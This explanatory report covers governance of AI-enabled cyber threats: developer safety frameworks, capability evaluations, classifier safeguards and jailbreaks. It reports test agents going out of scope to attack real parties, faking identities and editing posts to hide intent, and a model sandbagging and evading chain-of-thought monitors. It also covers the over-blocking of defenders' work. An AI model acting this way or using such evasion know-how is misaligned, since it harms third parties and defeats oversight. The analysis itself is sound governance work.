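# Governing AI-enabled cyber threats: developer safeguards, vulnerability disclosure and international security standards

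## What are AI-enabled cyber threats, and whom could rules reach?

AI-enabled cyber threats are dangers to computer systems, and to the people who depend on them, from attacks in which artificial intelligence does some or all of the work. That work includes finding a weakness in a program, writing code that exploits it, and moving from machine to machine inside a company's network. It used to require skilled people, but during 2025 and 2026 general-purpose AI models became able to do much of it with little human help. Defenders use the same models to find and repair weaknesses in their own software, so a rule that keeps a model from attackers may also keep it from defenders.

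A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose developer lets anyone download its weights. An agent is a model that works through many steps on its own, using tools such as a web browser. A classifier is a smaller AI system that checks a model's requests and answers and blocks those it rates as dangerous. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past such protections.

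### From flaw to fix

Suppose that a program hospitals use to exchange scans copies each incoming file into memory without checking its length. An overlong file spills into neighbouring memory, and someone who builds the file with care can make the hospital's computer run instructions of their own. The missing check is a vulnerability. The specially built file is an exploit. As long as the program's maker knows nothing about the problem, the vulnerability is a zero-day, because the maker has had no days in which to fix it. (People also use the word for a flaw that attackers exploit before a fix exists.)

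Now an outside researcher finds the missing check and reports it privately. Many large companies run bug bounty programmes, which pay for each valid report. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) counts about 7,200 outside people and teams credited with finding at least one vulnerability in 2024. The maker's engineers reproduce the fault, add the check and release a patch, which is new code that replaces the faulty part. The flaw also gets a CVE number and an entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public international catalogue. The entry lists the affected product, the severity of the flaw and usually the finder. Other catalogues list the vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used.

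Publication helps the hospitals learn that they need the patch, but it also helps attackers learn where to look. Research that Mosk cites found that attacks on a vulnerability can grow by several orders of magnitude once it is public. Most flaws never attract an attack. Before Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave the large US firms in Mosk's study early access to a powerful model, attackers exploited about 1.4% of those firms' vulnerabilities within a month of disclosure. The worst case is a zero-day that attackers find first. Even after someone detects the attack, the flaw stays open for a median of 9 days and a mean of 34, which implies that a minority stay open far longer. A patch also protects only those who install it, and Mosk's data cover when makers fixed their software but not when users updated theirs.

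AI speeds up some of these steps more than others. A capable model can read the code, guess where it might fail, test the guess and return a working exploit, work that Mosk estimates takes a skilled researcher weeks. It can also draft the patch, but someone at the hospital still has to take the scanner system offline and update it.

### Misuse, and models acting without permission

OpenAI rated Astra's cyber abilities "critical" and, in its assessment, distinguished two ways the model could lead to severe harm. Malicious people could use it, or it could take action that nobody authorised. A rule that guards against one may do nothing about the other.

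Misuse is the more familiar of the two. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a US House subcommittee that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used advanced agents to scout targets, break in, move through networks and steal data. Meserole also said that less skilled criminals had used AI to write and sell ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that the large AI developers support.

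The clearest public account of unauthorised action by AI agents is *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government laboratory that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. It describes a test that went wrong in late July. Staff set agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network and ran it 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent turned to the live internet and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst sequence, an agent proposed malicious code to a public open-source project, looked up the project's maintainers (the people who keep the software working), and invented several identities to press one of them to approve it. When someone challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. A human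 maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI made the episode possible by opening internet access and switching off the developers' cyber classifiers, as evaluators commonly do to see a model's full ability. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope. That only partly explains the behaviour, because agents also went out of scope in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI could not establish whether the agents believed the targets were real. In September AISI reported that another model, GPT-6 Astra, attempted attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

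Nobody at AISI wanted to harm the project, so checking the user's identity and motives, a standard defence against misuse, would not have helped. AISI chose to limit network access more tightly and to use monitoring that can stop an agent while it runs.

### How able the models are

AISI measures hacking ability in two ways. Capture-the-flag exercises are puzzles in which the model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Cyber ranges are simulated networks in which it must chain many steps together. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives April 2026 results for a model that Anthropic had just announced. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network,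 from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

These were easy targets. The simulated network had no active defenders or defensive tools, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the attack started with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems but declined to say whether it could beat well-defended ones. The model also failed a range built around industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the office-network part, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems.

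AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had improved on these results, finishing The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial range in 3 of 10. The post also tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert needs. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, and then Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exceeded both trends. It is hard to say by how much, because AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

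Meserole disputes that any of this was a jump. He cites a 2025 forecast that the best models would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, in early 2026. The leaders stood at around 80% at the start of the year, and Mythos reached 93%, which he considers only slightly above the projection. But when scores are close to 100%, a small gap in score can hide a large gap in ability. Mythos failed 7% of the tasks, while the forecast implied 13%. The new models also beat the trend in AISI's measurements, which test hacking directly. Meserole's broader point that the direction was visible in advance is better supported, since AI systems were already finding unknown flaws in widely used open-source software in 2024 and 2025.

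AISI's latest result removes part of the April caveat. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, covers a range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AFP's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) says the range imitates the network of a company that produces sensitive commercial research. Both Astra models broke in without human help in every run that they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July incident, failed every time. AISI had again disabled the cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what a member of the public can get the models to do.

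### What attackers did in autumn 2026

On 22 June the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier models would transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote, as quoted in Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns* (2026). They also cautioned that organisations' assumptions about their own risk could be out of date within months, according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). Reuters found the three-page statement light on detail. Most of it repeated standard advice, such as patching promptly and keeping systems off the internet unless they need to be online.

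The first official report of a large change came on 24 November, when Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using what the agency calls agentic offensive frameworks, programs that let a model operate hacking tools by itself. Security professionals built such programs to test their own defences, but attackers combine them with cheap open models or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers. The most prominent framework, Artex, reportedly played a part in an October breach of the European Commission, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

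The NCSC insisted that nothing about the attacks was novel, since the weaknesses were old and the tools did nothing beyond a typical attacker's means. The speed, persistence and cost of attacks had changed. An attacker using an agent to search exhaustively can find in minutes a forgotten key that might have gone unnoticed for years. Ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The frameworks are also noisy and so easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that later ones might be stealthier. Its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), similarly says that AI makes hostile groups faster and more efficient but is unlikely to change what they want.

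Three weeks earlier, on 3 November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, launched that review and spoke of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had not yet seen exploitation grow in line with the number of newly found flaws. That is compatible with the later rise if the autumn's attackers mostly used old weaknesses, as the NCSC described. The autumn therefore only partly confirms the Five Eyes warning. The agencies had warned about frontier models, but much of the autumn's activity used cheaper ones. Martin's report of the rise also doesn't quantify it.

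The NCSC took a sharper tone after AISI's December result. The title of its response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), contrasts with the reassurance of the week before, though the response concerned a laboratory measurement of the strongest models, while the reassurance concerned what criminals were actually using.

### Whom a rule could bind

Hacking is already a crime in most countries, and many attackers live beyond the reach of courts in their victims' countries. Debates about new rules therefore mostly concern parties other than the attackers.

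Rules could most obviously reach developers, who are few and large and decide what a model learns, which classifiers surround it and who may use it. That control weakens once a developer publishes the weights, because anyone who runs a copy can leave the classifiers out. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier; through most of 2025 the lag had been 6 to 10 months. Both models come from Chinese companies, which a British or American duty on developers would not easily bind. AISI cautioned that the finding does not predict whether open models will match the more recent leap in capability of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

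A hosting provider runs models on its own computers for paying customers. It can see their accounts, payments and requests, and can cut them off. Rules for hosting providers could reach some people who use open-weight models, and perhaps the resellers the NCSC describes, but not people who run the models on their own hardware.

Other rules could apply to the software under attack. A law can require companies to patch the software they sell, but much of the world's software depends on maintainers who are often unpaid. Horne said that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used free operating system, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month. A legal deadline for volunteers might lead some to stop, so it seems more practical to regulate the companies that send them reports or earn money from their code.

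The operator of the attacked system, the hospital in the example above, installs the patches and looks after the keys. If the NCSC is right about how preventable the autumn's attacks were, duties on operators would have stopped more of them than any restriction on frontier models. Such duties are hard to fund, though, and Meserole expects the greatest harm among small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government, which have weak defences but were previously not worth a skilled attacker's time.

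States write the rules for everyone else and can also intervene directly. Reuters reported that Anthropic disabled a version of Mythos in June after the US government ordered it to suspend foreign access. States are also participants. Some sponsor the groups that use Artex, and a British government body's agents targeted an open-source project in July. A state can restrain its own agencies through domestic law, but it has to rely on agreements and pressure to restrain other states.

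## When does a developer treat a model as too dangerous to release without extra protection?

Much of what developers do before releasing a model follows from their own frontier safety frameworks, which are published plans for deciding whether a model has become dangerous and what to do if it has. Some laws now require large developers to publish a framework, but the companies still choose most of the contents. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that tests frontier models, compares the frameworks of twelve companies. Nine of the companies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they promise stronger protection. Nine also describe conditions under which they would hold back a release, and eight describe conditions for halting development.

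### From threat model to release decision

A developer starts with a threat model, an account of who might use the AI model to do harm, to whom and by what steps. Suppose the developer is worried that a ransomware gang without skilled programmers will attack a hospital. Its staff list the stages of the attack, from choosing the hospital to locking its files, and ask where the gang would normally get stuck. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) calls these points bottlenecks and advises companies to concentrate on them, since help with a step the gang could already manage changes little. The report is based on discussions among the Forum's member companies, so it is a good guide to what the industry agrees on but weaker evidence that the industry is right.

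Next, the developer sets a threshold. It could be based on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. It could also be based on a maximum acceptable probability of harm, which is closer to what people care about but hard to estimate well. Most companies have compromised by basing their thresholds on the model's abilities. Their cyber thresholds mainly reflect fears that a model will let unskilled people carry out sophisticated attacks, or that it will carry out whole attacks by itself. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the frameworks barely cover what the most skilled and best-funded groups would gain, although those groups could do the most damage. Many thresholds also depend on whether the model's help is "significant" or "meaningful", and the companies have not agreed on what those words mean.

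A developer can also define the threshold with a number. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer, sets its cyber threshold at succeeding half the time on hacking tasks that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before building a model that capable, the developer would have to protect its weights against theft by most attackers, and before releasing it, verify the identity of customers who want its advanced cyber abilities. METR warns that these measures may not be enough. A numerical threshold leaves less room for argument, but it can go out of date quickly. Mythos Preview's results on AISI's longest tasks suggest that the best models have already passed METR's example threshold.

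Testers then compare the model with the threshold. They may give it hacking puzzles, have it attack a simulated network, or ask security experts to see what they can get it to do. They may also run a controlled trial in which some participants use the model and others use only ordinary tools such as a search engine. All of these methods have weaknesses. The model's training data may have included published solutions to the puzzles, and simulated networks often have no defenders. Results also depend on the tools testers give the model, which vary between companies. The Forum recommends judging on accumulated evidence but concedes that it is still unclear what combination of results should count as crossing a threshold.

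If the model crosses the threshold, the developer adds safeguards. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, use classifiers to screen inputs and outputs, and limit who may use it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable when they approve the company's regular risk reports. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve if the case for accepting the risk relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks.

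### How the cyber thresholds differ

The table compares the cyber provisions of four developers. The OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta entries follow the Frontier Model Forum's comparison of January 2026, and the Anthropic entries come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Google DeepMind's framework dates from September 2025 and Meta's from July 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). A "hardened" system is one whose owners have configured it to resist attack.

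| Developer | Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | It "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and use of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" |
| OpenAI | Critical | With tools but no human intervention, it can build working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems"; or, given only a broad goal, it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies" for attacking hardened targets |
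| Anthropic | Tier 1 | It gives meaningful technical help with attacks that use known techniques, but large operations still need people |
| Anthropic | Tier 2 | It runs operations entirely by itself, develops new means of attack and adapts to keep its access |
| Google DeepMind | Cyber uplift level 1 | It helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
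| Meta | Cyber 1 | It automates the complete takeover of a company-sized network that follows best security practice |
| Meta | Cyber 2 | It finds and reliably exploits critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can find and patch them |
| Meta | Cyber 3 | It causes widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud and scams |

OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches its High level. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

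Google DeepMind's wording leaves the most to judgement, because the company has to decide both how much help is enough and what scale counts as severe. Meta ties its zero-day threshold to how fast defenders work, so a model that found a thousand serious flaws might stay below it if defenders repaired them first. The same level name can also mean different things at different companies. Microsoft uses "critical" for a model that gives a low-skilled person meaningful help in finding and exploiting major vulnerabilities, which a model could do long before it met OpenAI's definition of "critical".

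Anthropic's earlier Responsible Scaling Policy covered cyber operations. The threshold table in the current version covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but not cyberattacks. The two cyber tiers are now in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic wrote to meet its legal obligations, while the scaling policy remains voluntary. The company's risk reports are only required to cover the scaling policy's list, so they need not include cyber.

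### How OpenAI assessed Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it had concluded the night before, based on several days of testing and on expert assessments, that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It began to treat Astra as possibly Critical before establishing that it was. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of its weights, and monitored every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. It also paused internal work that did not yet meet the new controls and promised to let government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

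By 1 September OpenAI had more evidence, reporting that Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working exploits. The test uses 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. According to Anthropic's system card, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 along with the patch for the flaw, and must build an exploit for the vulnerable copy. Automatic checks give credit for 16 steps, from triggering a crash to running any code the attacker chooses. The checks also rearrange V8's memory between runs, so a model cannot pass by reusing an address that worked once.

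That precaution does not stop a model from remembering how someone else exploited a flaw. The flaws were public, and discussions of them may have been in Astra's training data, a problem known as contamination. OpenAI therefore built a replacement test from 20 high-severity V8 flaws that had become public more recently, in a set labelled June to August 2026. Astra got its own code to run much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and wrote far less text. It also discovered two zero-days and used them in an exploit, and OpenAI began reporting them to the maintainers. The zero-days are better evidence than the perfect score, since a model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody had published. OpenAI obtained these results with the access it gives approved cyber defenders, not the settings ordinary users get.

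Both tests started from known flaws, while the Critical definition concerns unknown ones. OpenAI also had experts test Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, Astra found unknown vulnerabilities and built an attack that began when someone opened an HTML file. The attack escaped the sandbox, which keeps web pages away from the rest of the computer, and ran commands on the machine. In the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user account to full control. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, its first model at that level.

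The published evidence doesn't match the definition exactly. The definition refers to "many" critical systems, and the examples cover one browser, one browser engine and one operating system. The definition also requires that no human intervene, whereas OpenAI makes the weaker claim in its summary that Astra works "without a person guiding each step". OpenAI had to infer that a model able to defeat these systems could defeat many others. The inference is reasonable, and if it is wrong, the main consequence is lost time. Astra's success in AISI's December test has since made the rating easier to defend.

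OpenAI released the model on 3 September, two days after the designation. Its framework does not forbid releasing a model rated Critical, and the company judged that its safeguards had reduced the risk of severe harm enough. It had trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests, added monitoring that can stop an agent, and initially limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. For internal use, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it had required models to pass alignment tests before staff could use them and had set up monitors that alert people who can halt a task.

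One of these safeguards, monitoring a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before acting), had a known weakness. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage. OpenAI points out that this happened largely under instruction and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. On 9 September, OpenAI expanded the system card's account of its limits, adding that observing no failures does not establish reliability in every setting.

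On the day OpenAI rated Astra Critical, Anthropic put its own model, Mythos 5.1, in its lower cyber tier, although the model had produced full exploits in 222 of 410 ExploitBench runs and 245 of 250 trials on Firefox 147. The Firefox trials removed the browser's sandbox and used a version with known flaws, which Firefox 148 fixed. Anthropic said that the model was getting closer to Tier 2 but had not yet shown novel offensive ability. The two companies' ExploitBench scores may not be comparable because testing conditions differed, and Astra may be better at cyberattacks.

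A model's formal tier has not been the only trigger for extra protection at Anthropic. Despite the lower rating, the company judged Mythos 5.1 capable enough to need additional cyber safeguards, and it gave the public a more restricted configuration called Fable 5.1. In April, it had limited Mythos Preview to selected defenders and software providers until it had stronger protections against misuse.

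### When a developer can no longer argue from inability

Developers of weaker models could make a simpler safety case, meaning a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that the risk from a system is acceptable. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024) shows how to argue that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to do serious cyber harm. In the hospital example, a developer could argue that the gang cannot succeed unless the model moves from one machine to another inside the network. If the model fails an easier version of that task in testing, even with good tools and many attempts, the developer could conclude that it cannot supply what the gang lacks.

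Each step can go wrong. The gang may have a route that the threat model missed, or the testers may not have drawn out the model's full ability. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its log of policy changes that some early evaluations omitted basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. A model might also fail deliberately. OpenAI found that Astra can hide deliberate underperformance when told to, which is a problem for future inability arguments, although Astra's own rating did not depend on one.

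Once a model succeeds at the hacking tasks, the developer can no longer argue that it lacks the ability. The developer has to show instead that malicious users cannot get at the ability, that thieves cannot take the weights, and that the model will not use the ability without permission. This is harder to demonstrate, because people trying to get round a safeguard learn from their failures, whereas a hacking task stays the same however often the model attempts it. Testers who find no serious jailbreak have shown only that they did not find one in the time they had. Anthropic concludes that jailbreaking Fable 5.1 appears "extremely difficult, though not impossible".

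Anthropic also makes a kind of inability argument for Fable 5.1. On most of its interfaces, requests flagged by classifiers go to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifiers fired consistently in all of Anthropic's cyber capability tests, so the company concludes that Fable 5.1 gives the public no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does. This claim applies to the product rather than the underlying model, so it would not hold for anyone who got past the classifiers.

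### Self-set thresholds and outside testing

The company that earns money from releasing a model also sets the threshold, runs most of the tests and decides what words like "many" and "novel" mean. It can also change the threshold if it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic's changes are the easiest to examine because it publishes a record of them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the AI governance research institute GovAI, notes that the original 2023 policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next danger level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own. The July version was the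 policy's ninth, and the fifth of 2026.

A developer can loosen its own rules without bad faith, as a smaller change by Anthropic shows. In 2024 the company reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days later than the three-month interval in its policy allowed. It then lengthened the interval to six months, saying that the shorter one had led to rushed and poorer testing. That may well be true, but an outside regulator could have asked for evidence before agreeing to the change.

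Anthropic's main defence of the 2026 rewrite is that a careful company may make matters worse by stopping alone. If its rivals continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. Some revisions have also increased scrutiny. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to require an external review of a risk report. OpenAI gave Astra its highest danger rating and delayed parts of its development and release, which is evidence against the cruder view that companies will always rate their products as safe. However, that delay lasted weeks, so it is weak evidence of what a company would do if its own rules kept a major model off the market for a year.

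Anthropic accepts much of the objection. It writes in its policy that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are good enough. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers answer to a government agency with authority to act on test results, including those for offensive cyber operations. Its own rules, however, require external review of a risk report only if the report has significant redactions and covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold, or if the trust asks for a review. Dangerous cyber abilities alone would not make a review compulsory.

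Government testing answers part of the objection. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), can run the same tasks on models from different companies and can also attack the safeguards and the product around each model. According to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's own account, CAISI looked for security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, and AISI submitted more than a dozen vulnerability reports, some of which led to fixes.

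Independent tests can also complicate a company's account of its model. In OpenAI's simulations of a difficult hacking evaluation, Astra never tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of tests without production safeguards. AISI's September simulations of unauthorised attacks suggested the opposite. Both results may be correct because the tests differed, but someone who saw only OpenAI's results would have a more favourable view of Astra.

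The two institutes depend on the access that developers give them. They test a particular version of a model at a particular time, and the developer can later change the classifiers or give the model new tools. The institutes can show that a model has an ability or that a safeguard fails, but they cannot prove that better prompting would find nothing more. They would also need to inspect the company itself, not just test the model, to check whether it protects its weights properly or monitors every agent its staff run, as OpenAI says it does for Astra. OpenAI itself decided that Astra's remaining risk was acceptable.

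## How do safeguards against cyber misuse work, and how well do they hold?

OpenAI based its decision to release Astra on several safeguards working together, which security engineers call defence in depth. According to NeuralTrust, an AI security company, OpenAI took this approach with GPT-5.6, the previous generation, because severe harm takes a chain of successful steps and the developer can place barriers all along the chain. This reasoning is sound but incomplete, because an attacker who fails at one step can often try it again or get help with it from a weaker model that has fewer barriers.

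### Training the model to refuse

After its first round of training, a model may help someone break into a computer system as readily as it helps with a harmless request. Developers train it further on examples of good answers, including refusals, and use reinforcement learning to reward the answers that human or AI graders prefer. Agents complicate this because a model can refuse in its reply and still do damage with its tools. OpenAI therefore also trains its models in simulated working environments, some based on real cyber-related usage, where they must both act and reply safely.

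Refusal training blocks harmful requests that users don't try to disguise, but the model keeps the ability to fulfil them. The Frontier Model Forum warns in its report on mitigations that a model trained to refuse a direct request may still comply when someone rewords it, splits it into steps or changes the context. Anyone who can retrain the model can undo the refusals quickly, sometimes with a few dozen examples. Refusal training therefore offers little protection against a determined user of an open-weight model.

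### Classifiers around the model and inside it

The easiest classifier to set up is an ordinary language model instructed to say whether a text is harmful. Developers can adjust it in minutes, but running a second large model on every request is slow and expensive, and a smaller one makes more mistakes. A classifier trained for the purpose costs less to run and can check an answer as the main model writes it, stopping it partway through if necessary. Anthropic trains its classifiers on examples that another model generates from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. According to the Frontier Model Forum, these classifiers withstood thousands of hours of human attempts to find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

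Classifiers of this kind analyze only the text, while others analyze the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The simplest version, a linear probe, multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total passes a cutoff. A probe adds almost no delay, and it can sometimes detect a harmful answer even when the wording looks innocent. But developers generally have to retrain it for each new model, and it may miss cases more complex than its training examples.

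OpenAI added activation classifiers with GPT-5.6. According to NeuralTrust, when the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether to block it or let it continue. Every conversation also passes through a fast classifier that picks out cyber and biology topics, and a slower model then reasons about whether the flagged content breaks the rules. The slower model therefore runs only on conversations that might need it, but a cyber request that the fast classifier fails to recognise may never reach it.

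A classifier that judges conversations one at a time would miss some attacks even if it made no mistakes, because each conversation may contain nothing it should block. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes users who combine individually permissible steps across several sessions, accounts and products.

### Accounts, logs and suspensions

To catch that kind of misuse, a developer has to look at who is asking and what else they have asked. OpenAI trained Astra with a second, more cautious refusal boundary for accounts that the company assesses as higher risk. For these accounts, Astra refuses most dual-use requests, which could serve either attack or defence and which ordinary users can normally get help with. The monitoring systems also use more context for these accounts.

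All of this depends on rating accounts correctly. A new account has no history, and an attacker who takes over a trusted customer's account inherits a good one. OpenAI lists compromised trusted identities among the threats it plans for. Developers are also likely to distrust some legitimate users, because professionals who test companies' defences make many of the same requests as attackers.

Developers also keep logs and search them later for patterns that the real-time checks missed. This is cheap and shows what the classifiers fail to catch, but by then the model has already given its answer. It also requires the company to store what people type. Mowshowitz pointed out in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that anyone who uses Fable 5 has to accept 30 days of data retention. If a developer deletes its logs after a month, they may never contain the whole of an attack prepared over six months.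 Human reviewers are better than classifiers at ambiguous cases, but there are far too few of them to read everything.

When a review finds abuse, the developer can end the session, suspend the account or, in severe cases, go to the police. Suspension interrupts an attacker who needs the model's help over many steps, but it is much less effective against someone who can open another account or buy access from one of the illegal resellers that Britain's NCSC described in November. Identity checks make a new account harder to get, but they also leave other users with less privacy.

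### Anthropic's safety margin

Classifiers that screen cyber requests have no clean cutoff between what to allow and what to block, because a program's maintainer and an attacker may ask for help finding its flaws in exactly the same words. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers that block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic also sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless, an extra band it calls the safety margin, so only requests that look very clearly safe get through.

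The margin reduces the number of harmful requests that the classifiers let through by mistake, and it makes small jailbreaks less dangerous. A trick that moves the effective cutoff a little will usually unlock only something in the margin, which was unlikely to do harm anyway. For Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, Anthropic made the margin much wider than in any earlier launch. It expected users to find this frustrating but accepted that so it could offer the model's other abilities to everyone.

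The margin faced an early test in June, when Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them, which led to a government order and a brief suspension of the model. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code. This supports Anthropic's view that the jailbreak had reached only the margin. However, Anthropic was assessing its own product, and results on the flaws in Amazon's report are weaker evidence of what the technique might have produced against harder targets.

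Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Its engineers had already studied that technique, so the classifier can't be expected to block unfamiliar ones at the same rate. The company says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". As of the end of June, nobody had reported a universal jailbreak of Fable 5.

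The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic gives no rate. When it flags a request, the user gets a notice and an answer from the older Claude Opus 4.8. For an everyday bug, that answer may be nearly as good, since Opus 4.8 could find the flaws in Amazon's report. The loss is greater for a maintainer who wants to find the hardest flaws before an attacker does, because the newer model is better at finding them.

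Anthropic has since allowed some of the work that the margin had blocked. It designed the safeguards on Fable 5.1 to block the same risky exchanges as those on Fable 5, except that they allow vulnerability discovery in source code. This is some of the most useful work a defender can do with such a model, and the earlier classifiers treated it as ambiguous.

OpenAI's customers have had similar problems. At Astra's launch, OpenAI warned that its checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including long-running agents and tasks with no obvious connection to security. If the monitor for unauthorised behaviour pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, it may ask the user to review the action. A task run through the programming interface stops instead, which is worse for a company that has left an agent working overnight. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new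 model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the frontier models.

### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Simple arithmetic explains much of this frustration. In a hypothetical example, a model receives one million cyber requests, and one in a thousand is malicious. A classifier catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the others.

| | Malicious | Harmless |
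|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 990 | 49,950 |
| Allowed | 10 | 949,050 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 |

The classifier blocks 49,950 harmless requests and 990 malicious ones, so fewer than 2% of the blocked requests are malicious. Even a good classifier can produce this result, because harmless requests are so much more common that a small error rate on them leads to more blocks than a very high detection rate on malicious ones.

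Catching every malicious request would barely change the ratio of harmless to malicious requests blocked. Wrongly blocking 1% of harmless requests instead of 5% would reduce it to about 10 to 1. The ratio also falls when malicious requests are more common. If one request in a hundred were malicious, the original classifier would block only five harmless requests for each malicious one. This is a good reason to reserve the strictest settings for accounts that already look suspicious, provided that more of those accounts really do belong to attackers.

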